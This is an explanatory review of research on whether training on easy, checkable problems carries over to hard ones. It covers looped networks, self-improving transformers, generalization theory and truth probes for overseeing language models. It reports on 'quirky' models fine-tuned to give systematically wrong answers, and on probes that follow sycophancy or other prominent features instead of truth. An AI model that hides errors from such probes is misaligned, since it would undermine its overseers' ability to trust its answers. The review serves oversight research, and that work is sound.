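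The network seems to have learned something close to dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends one after another until only the route remains. Its output matched that method's on 98.8 percent of about 143,000 mazes, including ones with loops, where the method fails. The match is only approximate, because dead-end filling works from any starting square and the network doesn't. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that agrees with the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Adding more varied mazes to the training data fixed some of the failures but didn't improve performance on larger mazes.

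### Looped transformers and language models

Most language models are transformers, which normally stack many different layers. A looped transformer repeats one block instead. The version in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adds the original input back in at every loop, as recall does.

Overthinking affects these models too. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified looped transformer to identify which pairs of points in a graph are connected by a path. Each loop triples the distance over which the model can follow links. They trained it with three loops on chains of four points and tested it on chains of 16. It labeled every pair correctly with six loops, but made mistakes with fewer or more.

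Three loops don't fully resolve the training graphs, so the model learns to reduce its error by shifting its output slightly toward a uniform answer in which all points look equally connected. The share of the graph's own structure that remains after t loops is:

Share remaining = γ^((3^t − 1)/2)

Here γ is a learned number just below 1. If 99 percent remains after the three loops used in training, about 75 percent remains after six, 43 percent after seven and 8 percent after eight. Eventually the model reports connections that don't exist. A bias too small to notice in training becomes the main source of error. Yang, Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a developer can choose a safe number of loops for harder graphs from the training data alone.

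One common fix is to train the model to settle into a final state. According to *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026), that is the wrong target for some tasks, such as simulating a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes at every step. Settling also seems unnecessary for mazes, since Knutson and colleagues found that the network's internal state sometimes cycled forever while its answer stayed correct.

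*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined small looped transformers that follow chains of relations, such as a person's employer and then that employer's city. One model trained on inputs up to length 12 reused the same internal circuit on longer ones. But running more loops doesn't always extend a model's range. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), models trained with seven loops and with eight both learned chains of up to 16 steps.

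*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent language model with 3.5 billion parameters. The model repeats a block of four layers and has four more outside it. It was trained with a random number of repetitions, averaging about 32. Its score on GSM8K's word problems rose from zero with one repetition to 42 percent with 32. A more informative comparison is between recurrent and ordinary versions of the model trained on the same 180 billion tokens of text. The recurrent version scored 10 percent and the ordinary one scored 2 percent.

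These results show that repetition helps a language model reason, but they don't test easy-to-hard generalization, because nobody restricted the training data to easy problems. The same limitation applies to work on small recursive puzzle solvers. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained networks with 5 to 7 million parameters to improve their own draft answers repeatedly. One solved 87 percent of a set of very difficult Sudokus, while an earlier, larger model solved 55 percent. But its 1,000 training puzzles came from the same difficult set, so it learned from solutions to hard puzzles.

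### Training on self-labeled larger problems

Instead of running a network for longer, a developer can keep training it on larger problems and let it supply the labels. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, did this with a small standard transformer. For addition with the digits written in reverse order, the procedure was:

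1. Train the model on 2 million correctly labeled sums of numbers with up to 16 digits.
2. Have it answer 50,000 new sums of 17-digit numbers, with no answer key.
3. Train it further on the original data and its own answers.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

This works because the model can usually solve problems slightly longer than any it has trained on. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, even though it was given correct labels only for numbers of up to 16 digits.

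On other tasks, the model's mistakes built up, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. If some of its 11-digit answers are wrong, training on them leads it to make even more mistakes at 12 digits. The model could tolerate some wrong labels, especially in later rounds, but its performance collapsed once there were too many. Realistic mistakes, such as dropped digits, did more damage than random answers. The model also grew less accurate over time on the problems it had mislabeled, which suggests that it was memorizing its mistakes.

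Two filters removed many of the bad labels without an answer key. The first discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch, because the model's typical mistake on longer problems is to leave something out. For addition in the normal digit order, the model trained on unfiltered labels broke down within a few rounds. With the length filter, the model started at 10 digits and stayed above 98 percent accuracy up to 70.

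The second filter trains five models from different random starting points and keeps an answer only if at least four agree. On 5-by-6-digit multiplication, the models were right 31 percent of the time on average, but 93.3 percent of the answers that passed the vote were correct. The vote must have discarded more than half of the problems, because models averaging 31 percent accuracy can't produce four matching correct answers on nearly half of them. Discarding problems does little harm when a program can generate as many new ones as needed. With both filters, models trained on numbers of up to five digits went on to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly.

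Agreement among the five models is useful because they tend to make different mistakes, but as with panels of human labelers, a vote can't catch a mistake that they all share. The length filter relies on knowing that a harder problem should have a longer answer. One faster schedule more than halved the number of rounds for multiplication, but the researchers set such schedules by checking accuracy on the harder problems, which requires knowing the correct answers.

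### Written reasoning as added computation

Reasoning models get extra computation by writing, which plays much the same role as recurrence. Each word a model writes goes back into the same layers as input, so a long solution applies the same weights many times in sequence. The text serves as working memory, and the question remains part of the input throughout, much as it does in recurrent networks with recall.

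*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that written reasoning takes up more of the model's context as it grows, while looping adds no text. But each loop adds to the running time, and standard implementations also use more memory for every loop, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). Written reasoning helps with oversight because people can read the intermediate steps, though those steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

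Lee and colleagues' multiplication experiments are the most direct evidence on whether writing out intermediate steps helps with longer problems. Models trained without these steps did too poorly on larger numbers for self-improvement to be feasible. Models that wrote out the steps could sometimes handle slightly larger numbers, which was enough to begin self-improvement. However, they often skipped steps on the larger problems, and after seven rounds without filtering, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit multiplication was only 13.7 percent. Writing out steps allows a model to do a longer computation, but the model still has to learn to use it. This evidence comes from small models and one task. A better test would train a looped model and a model that writes out its steps on the same easy problems, then compare them on the same hard ones.

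### What carries over to oversight

In these experiments, one algorithm usually solves the problem at every size, and the easy examples demonstrate all of its operations. Recent work still tends to define difficulty this way. For example, *DART* (2026), a training method for recurrent networks, makes problems harder by enlarging them or by giving less information in the problem statement. The results are therefore encouraging mainly for hard tasks that are longer versions of easy ones.

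A hard research question may instead depend on a fact or concept that never appears in the easy problems, and repeating the same computation won't supply it. For example, Geiping and colleagues' model scored 38 percent on a set of science questions after 32 repetitions, and 49 percent when the researchers added a relevant fact to each question. Several ordinary models gained about as much, so the need for facts isn't specific to recurrent models. In the earlier reinforcement learning experiments, the need for a new method was a similar obstacle.

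Larger versions of a familiar task can differ from the training data in ways other than size, as the mazes with several exits from the start showed. Before trusting a model's answers on large problems, a laboratory could look for failures caused by these other differences by varying everything except size on problems small enough to label. This would take little effort for mazes, since a person can check a 9-by-9 maze in seconds.

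## Theory of when easy labels determine behavior on hard inputs

Two rules can agree on every easy input and disagree on hard ones. More easy labels can't distinguish such rules, so the model's behavior on hard inputs depends on which fitting rule training tends to find. For example, every maze in the training set for Bansal and colleagues' network started in a dead end, so a rule that worked only from dead ends fit the labels as well as one that worked from any square.

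In the smallest example, an input is two numbers, x1 and x2, each equal to 1 or −1, and the correct answer is their product. In the easy data, x2 is always 1, so the rule "answer x1" gets every easy input right. On the hard inputs, x2 is −1, so the correct answer is −x1 and the same rule is always wrong.

With only these two binary variables, four yes/no rules fit the easy data, because each of the two hard inputs could have either answer. Adding 13 binary variables that don't affect the answer raises the number of fitting rules to 2^16,384.

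### The preference for low-degree rules

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied which of these rules neural networks learn. They write every rule as a weighted sum of products of inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so x1 has degree 1 and x1·x2 has degree 2. Among the rules that fit the training data, the "min-degree interpolator" is the one with the least weight on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on. In the example above, it is x1.

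A majority vote of three people is (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2, where each vote is 1 or −1. This polynomial has degree 3. Suppose the first two people never both vote −1 in the training data. The min-degree interpolator is then (x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2, which has degree 2 and matches the majority on all six combinations of votes in the data. When the first two people do both vote −1, the majority is −1, but the interpolator gives 2x3 − 1. This is 1 if the third person votes 1, which has the wrong sign, and −3 if the third person votes −1, which has the right sign but the wrong size.

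Abbe and colleagues prove that training finds the min-degree interpolator in a random features model, a network whose hidden layer has random, fixed weights. The proof assumes that the correct answer depends on a fixed number of inputs while the total number of inputs, d, and the number of hidden units grow without limit. The output weights must start at zero, so that training finds the rule that fits the data with the smallest weights. A product of degree k needs squared weights of order d^k, so training favors low-degree rules. The proof also requires a suitable activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. ReLU, a very common one, gives only a weaker form of this preference.

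The other two theorems concern linear networks, which can't represent x1·x2. No theorem covers transformers, but in experiments with 15 input variables, transformers that read the whole input at once learned rules very close to the min-degree interpolator.

Language models use causal attention, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues ran the product example on transformers of this kind, with 14 irrelevant inputs. When x2 is always 1 in training, the learned rule has the form:

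(1 − α)x1 + αx1x2

On hard inputs this equals (1 − 2α)x1, so its sign is right only if α is above 0.5. For the first two positions in the input, α was −0.02 when the second input never varied, so the model had learned "x1" and was wrong on the hard inputs. When the first input never varied, α was 0.55, which gives the right sign but only a tenth of the right size. That model had no positional embeddings (the signals that mark each token's place), and adding them lowered α to 0.17, which gives the wrong sign. All of these models fitted the easy data, so a developer with only easy labels couldn't have told them apart.

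The low-degree preference implies that if a relevant factor never varies in the easy data, the model will leave it out. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves this in general for the min-degree interpolator. But even when every factor varies, the model can learn the wrong rule. Suppose the correct answer is x1·x2·x3, where each variable is 1 or −1, and the training data contain every input with at most one −1. The lower-degree rule x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 fits all of them, but on an input with two −1s it gives −3 when the answer is 1. Similarly, exercises that each contain one complication may not determine what a model does when two occur together.

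Knowledge of the task can eliminate some wrong rules. If swapping x1 and x2 never changes the answer, the hard input (1, −1) must have the same answer as the easy input (−1, 1). Abbe and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to counter the low-degree preference with a training penalty based on such symmetries. In the two-input example, however, symmetry doesn't determine the answer for (−1, −1).

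### Short programs and longer inputs

A transformer doesn't always learn the min-degree interpolator, the lowest-degree function that fits its training data. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to report whether all 20 bits of an input were 1, using data in which the last five bits were always 1. The min-degree interpolator ignores those five bits, but the transformer was right on every test input, including those whose only 0 was among the last five. Zhou and colleagues explain that one attention layer can search the whole input for a 0, and that leaving out the last five positions would be more complicated.

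Abbe and colleagues call this a boundary case because every input was relevant to the answer. In their test on a product of four inputs, a transformer almost recovered the correct rule when those were the only inputs, but it moved to the low-degree rule after they added a few irrelevant ones. Real problems usually contain a lot of irrelevant detail, which favors their view, although real problems are also rarely lists of independent bits.

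Zhou and colleagues propose measuring simplicity by the length of a program in RASP-L, a restricted programming language whose operations match what transformer layers do easily. It has no loops and allows almost no arithmetic on positions. They conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably succeed on longer ones if three conditions hold:

- a single transformer can solve the task at every length;
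- a short RASP-L program can express the solution;
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and fails elsewhere.

The third condition matters for choosing easy data. On a counting task, models trained on sequences of many lengths succeeded at double the training length, while models trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem, using a related language called C-RASP that can count symbols, add and compare. A C-RASP program can compute majority by counting the 1s and the 0s and comparing the totals. They prove that no C-RASP program can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' experiments, in which transformers did no better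 than chance on parity once the strings were five tokens longer than in training. When the models wrote down the running parity as they went, with markers for position, all of those trained on lengths up to 40 were perfect at length 50.

The theorem describes an idealized learner that, for each n, picks a transformer that nearly minimizes a measure of complexity among all those that are correct on every input up to length n/2. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n for all sufficiently large n. This is because the complexity limit leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each incorrect one makes a mistake at some finite length, so training on inputs that are long enough eliminates all the incorrect ones.

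Real training is much messier than the theory assumes, but the theory predicted its results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The models generalized on the 13 tasks that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large, randomly initialized transformer mixes many computations and may not learn the right one.

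The theorem's main gap for oversight is that it doesn't say how long the training inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives explicit lengths for certain programs with one or two layers. But in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no method can compute a sufficient length for all two-layer C-RASP programs, even given a limit on the program's size. For example, suppose one rule always answers no, and another answers yes only when the input encodes a whole-number solution to a given equation. The two rules agree on every input too short to encode a solution, and no general method can determine whether such an equation has one. The result holds even for a learner that has every labeled string up to the chosen length.

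Actual transformers run at fixed precision, and the bounds for these are a little better. Yang and colleagues show that strings of length exponential in the program's size are enough for length generalization, and that the worst cases need at least one string that long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces this to polynomial growth by measuring strings after compression. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), it is still unknown whether some natural class between fixed-precision transformers and full C-RASP has manageable bounds.

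### One direction for correctness

These theories describe models that learn a task from scratch. On the elicitation account, a pretrained model already represents whether an answer is correct, and training on the labels only has to locate that representation. We can state exactly what this requires for a linear classifier on the model's activations.

For each question, let D be the activation vector for the right answer minus the vector for a wrong one. Suppose that at difficulty level t:

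D = a·u_t + noise

Here u_t is a unit vector in the direction of correctness, a is its strength, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. A classifier with unit weight vector w prefers the right answer when w·D is positive. Under the shared-direction assumption, u_t is the same at every level, so the best classifier for easy questions is also the best one for hard questions. Experiments with truth probes offer some support for a shared direction.

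Now suppose the direction rotates by an angle θ between the easy and hard questions. A classifier that has learned the easy direction perfectly has accuracy:

Accuracy on hard questions = Φ((a/σ) × cos θ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If a/σ is 2, a classifier trained on hard labels would get 97.7 percent at any angle, and the results for the easy-trained classifier are:

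| Rotation | Accuracy on hard questions | SGR, with a floor of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 100% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 96% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 72% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 0% |
| 120° | 15.9% | −72% |

A moderate rotation lowers accuracy on hard questions only slightly, but past 90 degrees the classifier does worse than guessing. Its accuracy on easy questions is 97.7 percent in every row, so testing on easy questions doesn't reveal the problem, and training on more easy labels only aligns w more closely with the easy direction. If the direction turns steadily as problems get harder, transfer will be best between neighboring difficulty levels. Kordi and colleagues observed that pattern in fine-tuned models, though it could have other causes.

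The learned direction can also fail when the model represents correctness the same way on easy and hard questions. Suppose right answers to easy questions also sound more familiar than wrong ones, which adds b·v to D, where v is perpendicular to u. The classifier then learns the combined direction a·u + b·v. If right answers to hard questions sound less familiar than wrong ones by the same amount, the average of D becomes a·u − b·v, and the classifier's average score for the right answer is proportional to a² − b². When b is larger than a, the classifier usually picks the wrong answer. This is another instance of the x1·x2 problem. Agreement with what a human labeler would say could have the same effect as familiarity.

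For a few labels to be enough, correctness must not only keep its direction but also stand out from the other differences between answers. With n labeled questions and noise spread over k directions, the cosine between the learned direction and the true one is roughly 1/√(1 + (σ/a)² × k/n). If k is 100 and a/σ is again 2, ten labels give about 86 percent accuracy and 160 give 97 percent. With k at 4,000, accuracy with 160 labels is only 77 percent. Unlike rotation, this problem goes away with more easy labels.

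### Bounds for a change of distribution

Statistical learning theory has a standard guarantee for a model trained on one distribution and tested on another, due to Ben-David and colleagues. In the form that *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives, with easy problems as the source and hard ones as the target, it is:

Hard error ≤ easy error + ½d + β

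Two rules that the model could learn may disagree with each other at different rates on hard and easy inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these rates across all pairs of rules. The last term, β, is the lowest combined error on easy and hard inputs that any single rule achieves.

In the product example, the rules x1 and x1·x2 always agree on easy inputs and always disagree on hard ones, so ½d is 1. Both rules have zero easy error, and β is zero because x1·x2 is right everywhere. The bound on hard error is therefore 100 percent for both rules, although x1 gets every hard input wrong and x1·x2 gets them all right. The bound is the same because it depends on which rules the model could learn, while the actual hard error depends on which one training selects.

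The same thing happens whenever easy and hard inputs barely overlap. If all the hard problems are longer than the easy ones, a flexible network could follow one rule on short problems and the opposite rule on long ones. That possibility alone makes ½d equal to 1, even if length has nothing to do with the correct answer. With partial overlap, two rules that disagree on 10 percent of easy inputs and 90 percent of hard ones make ½d at least 0.8.

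Restricting the model to simpler rules lowers d but can raise β. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that a small divergence isn't enough when no available rule does well on both distributions. For example, if the direction of correctness reverses on hard questions, every linear classifier that does well on easy questions does badly on hard ones. Estimating β requires labels for hard questions, which the laboratory doesn't have.

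### Theorems about easy-to-hard training

Two recent theorems cover easy-to-hard training, but both include the hard problems in the training data. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analyze a task in which a model follows a chain of k lookups, alternating between tables in the prompt and hidden tables it must learn. They prove that if every training example has a full-length chain, a broad class of learners that serves as a model of gradient descent needs a number of examples or a running time exponential in k. Adding shorter chains, of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, reduces the requirement to a polynomial.

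*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that repeatedly trains on its own verified answers, moving up one difficulty level per round. It derives conditions under which this method has a higher guaranteed minimum performance than training on a fixed mixture of levels. The gap between levels must be moderate, the model must start out good enough, and each round must have enough questions.

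Their proof assumes that, for every model close to the starting one, accuracy on level i + 1 is at least (i/(i + 1))^β times accuracy on level i. This β is a constant unrelated to the one in the bound above. If β is 1, a model that gets 80 percent on level 1 must get at least 40 percent on level 2. The theorem therefore assumes some transfer from easy to hard rather than proving it. In the product example, a model that has learned "x1" violates the assumption because it gets 100 percent on the easy level and zero on the hard one. A laboratory would need to score answers at the harder level to check the assumption for its own model.

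## Truth probes trained on easy statements

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. If the model represents correctness the same way on easy and hard problems, a probe trained on statements people can check could also work on statements they can't. Training a probe doesn't change the model, so the probe can only draw on what the model already computes. But it might work even when the model's answers are wrong, for example because the model has learned to repeat its labelers' mistakes.

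### Fitting a probe

The usual method has four steps:

1. Give the model many simple statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Record the activations at one layer for the last token of each statement, when the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Fit a linear classifier to these activations, so that its score is high for true statements and low for false ones.
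4. Give the model a hard statement and apply the same classifier to its activations.

Researchers often fit the classifier with logistic regression. Difference-in-means is simpler and works like Mass Mean Shift in GENIES, but uses true and false statements instead of good and bad responses.

Studies of truth probes usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

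A flexible enough probe might learn a distinction that the model doesn't make. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by fitting probes to a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. On statements about animals, these probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the pretrained model.

Azaria and Mitchell trained truth classifiers on language models in 2023, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated statements. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark warned that such probes might detect features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

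Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported linear probes that transferred between sets of simple statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only the wording. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the probes correctly classified 97 percent of Spanish-English translations, versus 49 percent for the wording-only classifier.

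Training on "larger than" statements alone gave much worse results. On "smaller than" statements, the probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was right only 7 percent of the time, and the one for the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55 percent of the time. A "larger than" statement is true whenever its first number is bigger, so a probe can fit the training labels by detecting which number is bigger instead of whether the statement is true. Such a probe would get every "smaller than" statement wrong, as the wording-only classifier did. Training on both kinds of statement rules out this shortcut.

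### Contrast pairs and probes without labels

A contrast pair is the same question with two opposite answers appended, such as "Is 90 larger than 60? Yes" and "Is 90 larger than 60? No". Comparing the two sets of activations removes much of what they share, such as the topic. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, uses these pairs to fit a probe without labels. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the "yes" and "no" versions are true, CCS minimizes:

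Loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method divides statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is "true", so researchers usually use some labels to decide.

The two answers differ in features other than truth. If the prompt mentions a professor's opinion, exactly one answer agrees with the professor, so a probe that detects agreement can have the same low loss as one that detects truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS consistency condition. In its experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations.

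### Models trained to give wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests whether probes stay accurate when a model's answers are wrong. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, Bob's mistake is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so the model should accept 37 + 15 = 52 for Alice and 37 + 15 = 62 for Bob. The researchers made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and 12 datasets, which covered arithmetic, facts and language tasks.

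In the main tests, probes were trained on prompts with Alice and tested on prompts with Bob. On Alice's prompts, a probe that detects the truth fits the labels as well as one that detects what the model is about to answer, so only Bob's prompts can distinguish the two. In one version, the training prompts came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test prompts from the hardest quarter.

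The paper reports the performance gap recovered, but with a different ceiling and floor from those in weak-to-strong studies. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. The floor is that of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and then scored against the truth. These are the averages for the best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs:

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
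|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, all questions | Bob, all questions | 0.53 | About 0.85 | 0.89 | 89% |
| Alice, easy questions | Bob, hard questions | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 75% |

(The 0.85 follows from the other figures in its row.) When trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the probe fell short of the ceiling by 0.08 instead of 0.04. This is a good result, but the hard questions weren't much harder for the models, since the ceiling was only 0.02 lower on the hardest quarter than on all questions. Some difficulty measures were also crude. For questions about cities, difficulty was measured by population, which did not predict how well the models did.

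A low floor makes some individual results look better than they are. In the squaring task, the floor was an AUROC of 0.26, well below chance, because Bob's answers were so often the opposite of the truth. Recovering 75 percent of the gap there gives an AUROC of only about 0.68. Measured from 0.5, the recovery would be about 56 percent. The average floor was close to 0.5, so the overall figure of 75 percent isn't inflated in this way.

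Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore measured how far each layer's AUROC was above chance on data like the training set, and used the earliest layer that reached at least 95 percent of the best layer's margin. A laboratory could apply this rule without any labels for hard examples.

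CCS did worse than the supervised probes, recovering 54 percent of the gap when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions and only 15 percent when they fitted it to all questions. Adding unlabeled hard questions hurt it, even though a method that needs no labels ought to benefit from them. CCS was also sensitive to wording. For one model, Mistral 7B, its recovery fell from 67 percent to about zero when the question formats were mixed, while the best supervised probe's fell only from 87 to 83 percent.

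CCS did have one advantage for a laboratory that can only check easy questions, because its accuracy on those was a good guide to its accuracy on Bob's hard ones. Supervised probes that scored about the same on easy questions could score very differently on the hard ones.

Mallen and colleagues also used probes to flag answers that might be untrustworthy. They recorded the probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new question's scores were from that pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. A laboratory using this method would have to choose a cutoff, and a detector fitted to easy questions might also flag correct answers to hard ones.

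All of these results come from models that the researchers fine-tuned on correct labels whenever Alice appeared. This fine-tuning may have made the truth easier to read from the activations than in an ordinary model.

### From simple statements to exam questions

Bao and colleagues tested a larger change of task. They trained probes on simple statements about topics such as cities, animals and inventors, then tested them on MMLU's exam questions and TriviaQA's short trivia questions. For MMLU, they took 50 questions from each of 57 subjects and paired each question with one right and one wrong answer.

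The probes transferred to both tasks and generally did better when the prompt included solved examples. Wrong answers in three of the five examples hardly affected performance on MMLU, which suggests that the probes were detecting whether the final answer was correct rather than whether the whole text was.

On TriviaQA, the researchers used a probe to filter answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 55.3 percent of which were right. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of the answers, and 64.1 percent of those were right. These figures imply that it accepted about 93 percent of the right answers but also 65 percent of the wrong ones. Only about one in five of the answers it rejected was right, so the filter is more useful for discarding some bad answers than for confirming good ones.

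Probes trained on the simple statements generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself. A measure like the supervision gap recovered would therefore exceed 100 percent, but the MMLU probes probably set too low a ceiling. They had only about 4,000 training examples for activations of 4,096 numbers, so they could easily fit noise.

More capable models seemed to represent truth more consistently. Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, worked on four for Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe that worked may have done only slightly better than guessing.

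MMLU differs from simple statements in subject and format as well as difficulty, so these results don't isolate the effect of difficulty.

### Statements that take more steps to check

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) controlled difficulty more carefully by varying the number of steps needed to check a statement. Its factual statements all used the same knowledge about cities. The easiest contained one fact, and harder ones combined two facts or counted cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Its arithmetic statements had one, two or three operations. The paper tested two Llama 3 models and two Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

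Transfer got significantly worse after only a few extra steps. The probes were reliable mainly when the model could recall the facts, and failed when it had to compute and store intermediate results. This may explain why Bao and colleagues' probes transferred to exam questions, many of which depend mostly on recall. A laboratory's research questions are likely to need both knowledge and long reasoning.

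Poulis and colleagues also probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on single positive facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 of 32 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated facts was near zero, meaning they reversed true and false. They began to transfer well to negated facts only in the middle layers.

Mallen and colleagues' rule of using the earliest layer that does well on easy data would choose a layer around the fourth here, where the probe gets negated statements backward. The rule worked on their quirky models, but good results on easy statements don't guarantee that it has chosen the right layer. Adding negated statements to the easy data would reveal this failure, and people can label them just as reliably.

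Prompting the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probe learned, and could improve transfer between factual tasks. A probe can only read a judgment the model has made by the last token, so the prompt may help by getting the model to make one.

### Features more prominent than truth

Canavan and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks make these methods look too good. In February 2026, they published tests of probes and prompting methods on data with three complications: features more prominent than truth, unbalanced training sets, and questions with no definite answer. They trained their easy-to-hard probe, which used contrast pairs, on labeled comparisons of two numbers. They compared it with methods that used no labels and with methods that used correct labels for the harder task, which served as ceilings.

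For the first complication, they gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K word problems, one right and one wrong, and added a feature to one of the two at random. In the sycophancy version, the prompt said that a professor had reached the same answer as that solution. In the other versions, that solution had extra punctuation or was written in the past or future tense.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, the punctuation changed accuracy by at most 5 points and the change of tense by at most 2. The researchers think that agreement with the professor did the most harm because it is the feature most prominent to the model. A method that relied only on the professor's opinion would be right half the time, since the researchers chose which solution the professor favored at random.

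They found a similar problem in real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, made predictions that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, the predictions often matched the comment's toxicity at least as well as whether it was explicit.

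The easy labels could do little to prevent this, because number comparisons contain no professors or political opinions. Adding easy questions on which the professor is wrong would help, but a laboratory can add such questions only for features it already knows about.

### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

When people look for rare misconduct by an AI system, nearly all of their examples will be harmless. This could be a serious problem for CCS, which subtracts the average activation of the "true" versions of claims from each "true" version, and does the same for the "false" versions. If every claim in the training set is false, every "true" version is wrong and every "false" version is right, so subtracting the two averages should remove most of the difference between right and wrong.

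The results on GSM8K only partly matched this reasoning. CCS did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right. The balance of the harder data didn't affect the easy-to-hard probe, because it learned from the number comparisons.

This was a large advantage on a more realistic task, separating safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. With training sets that were 99 or 100 percent safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method without labels for the task exceeded 0.75. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

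Surprisingly, labels on number comparisons help to detect malware, but the dataset may contain a shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A classifier that recognized only that model's commands, and guessed on sequences without them, could reach 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79. The larger model reached 0.87, but some of that score may still reflect who wrote the commands.

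For questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions. A good method should give high scores to right solutions, low scores to wrong ones and intermediate scores to opinions. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics:

Relative confidence = ½Var(math) / (½Var(math) + ½Var(politics) + ¼(difference in means)²)

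This measure is 50 percent if the scores for mathematics and politics have the same distribution, and 100 percent if every opinion gets the average mathematics score. Every method without labels for the task scored below 60 percent, including the easy-to-hard probe, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. Their scores were therefore about as confident for political opinions as for mathematics.

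A probe trained on correct labels for the mathematics, with a target of 0.5 for the opinions, performed well, so the model's activations did contain the distinction. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the study, reports that some methods learned to separate mathematics from politics, while one prompting method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. A confident score on a research question may therefore not show that the model knows the answer.

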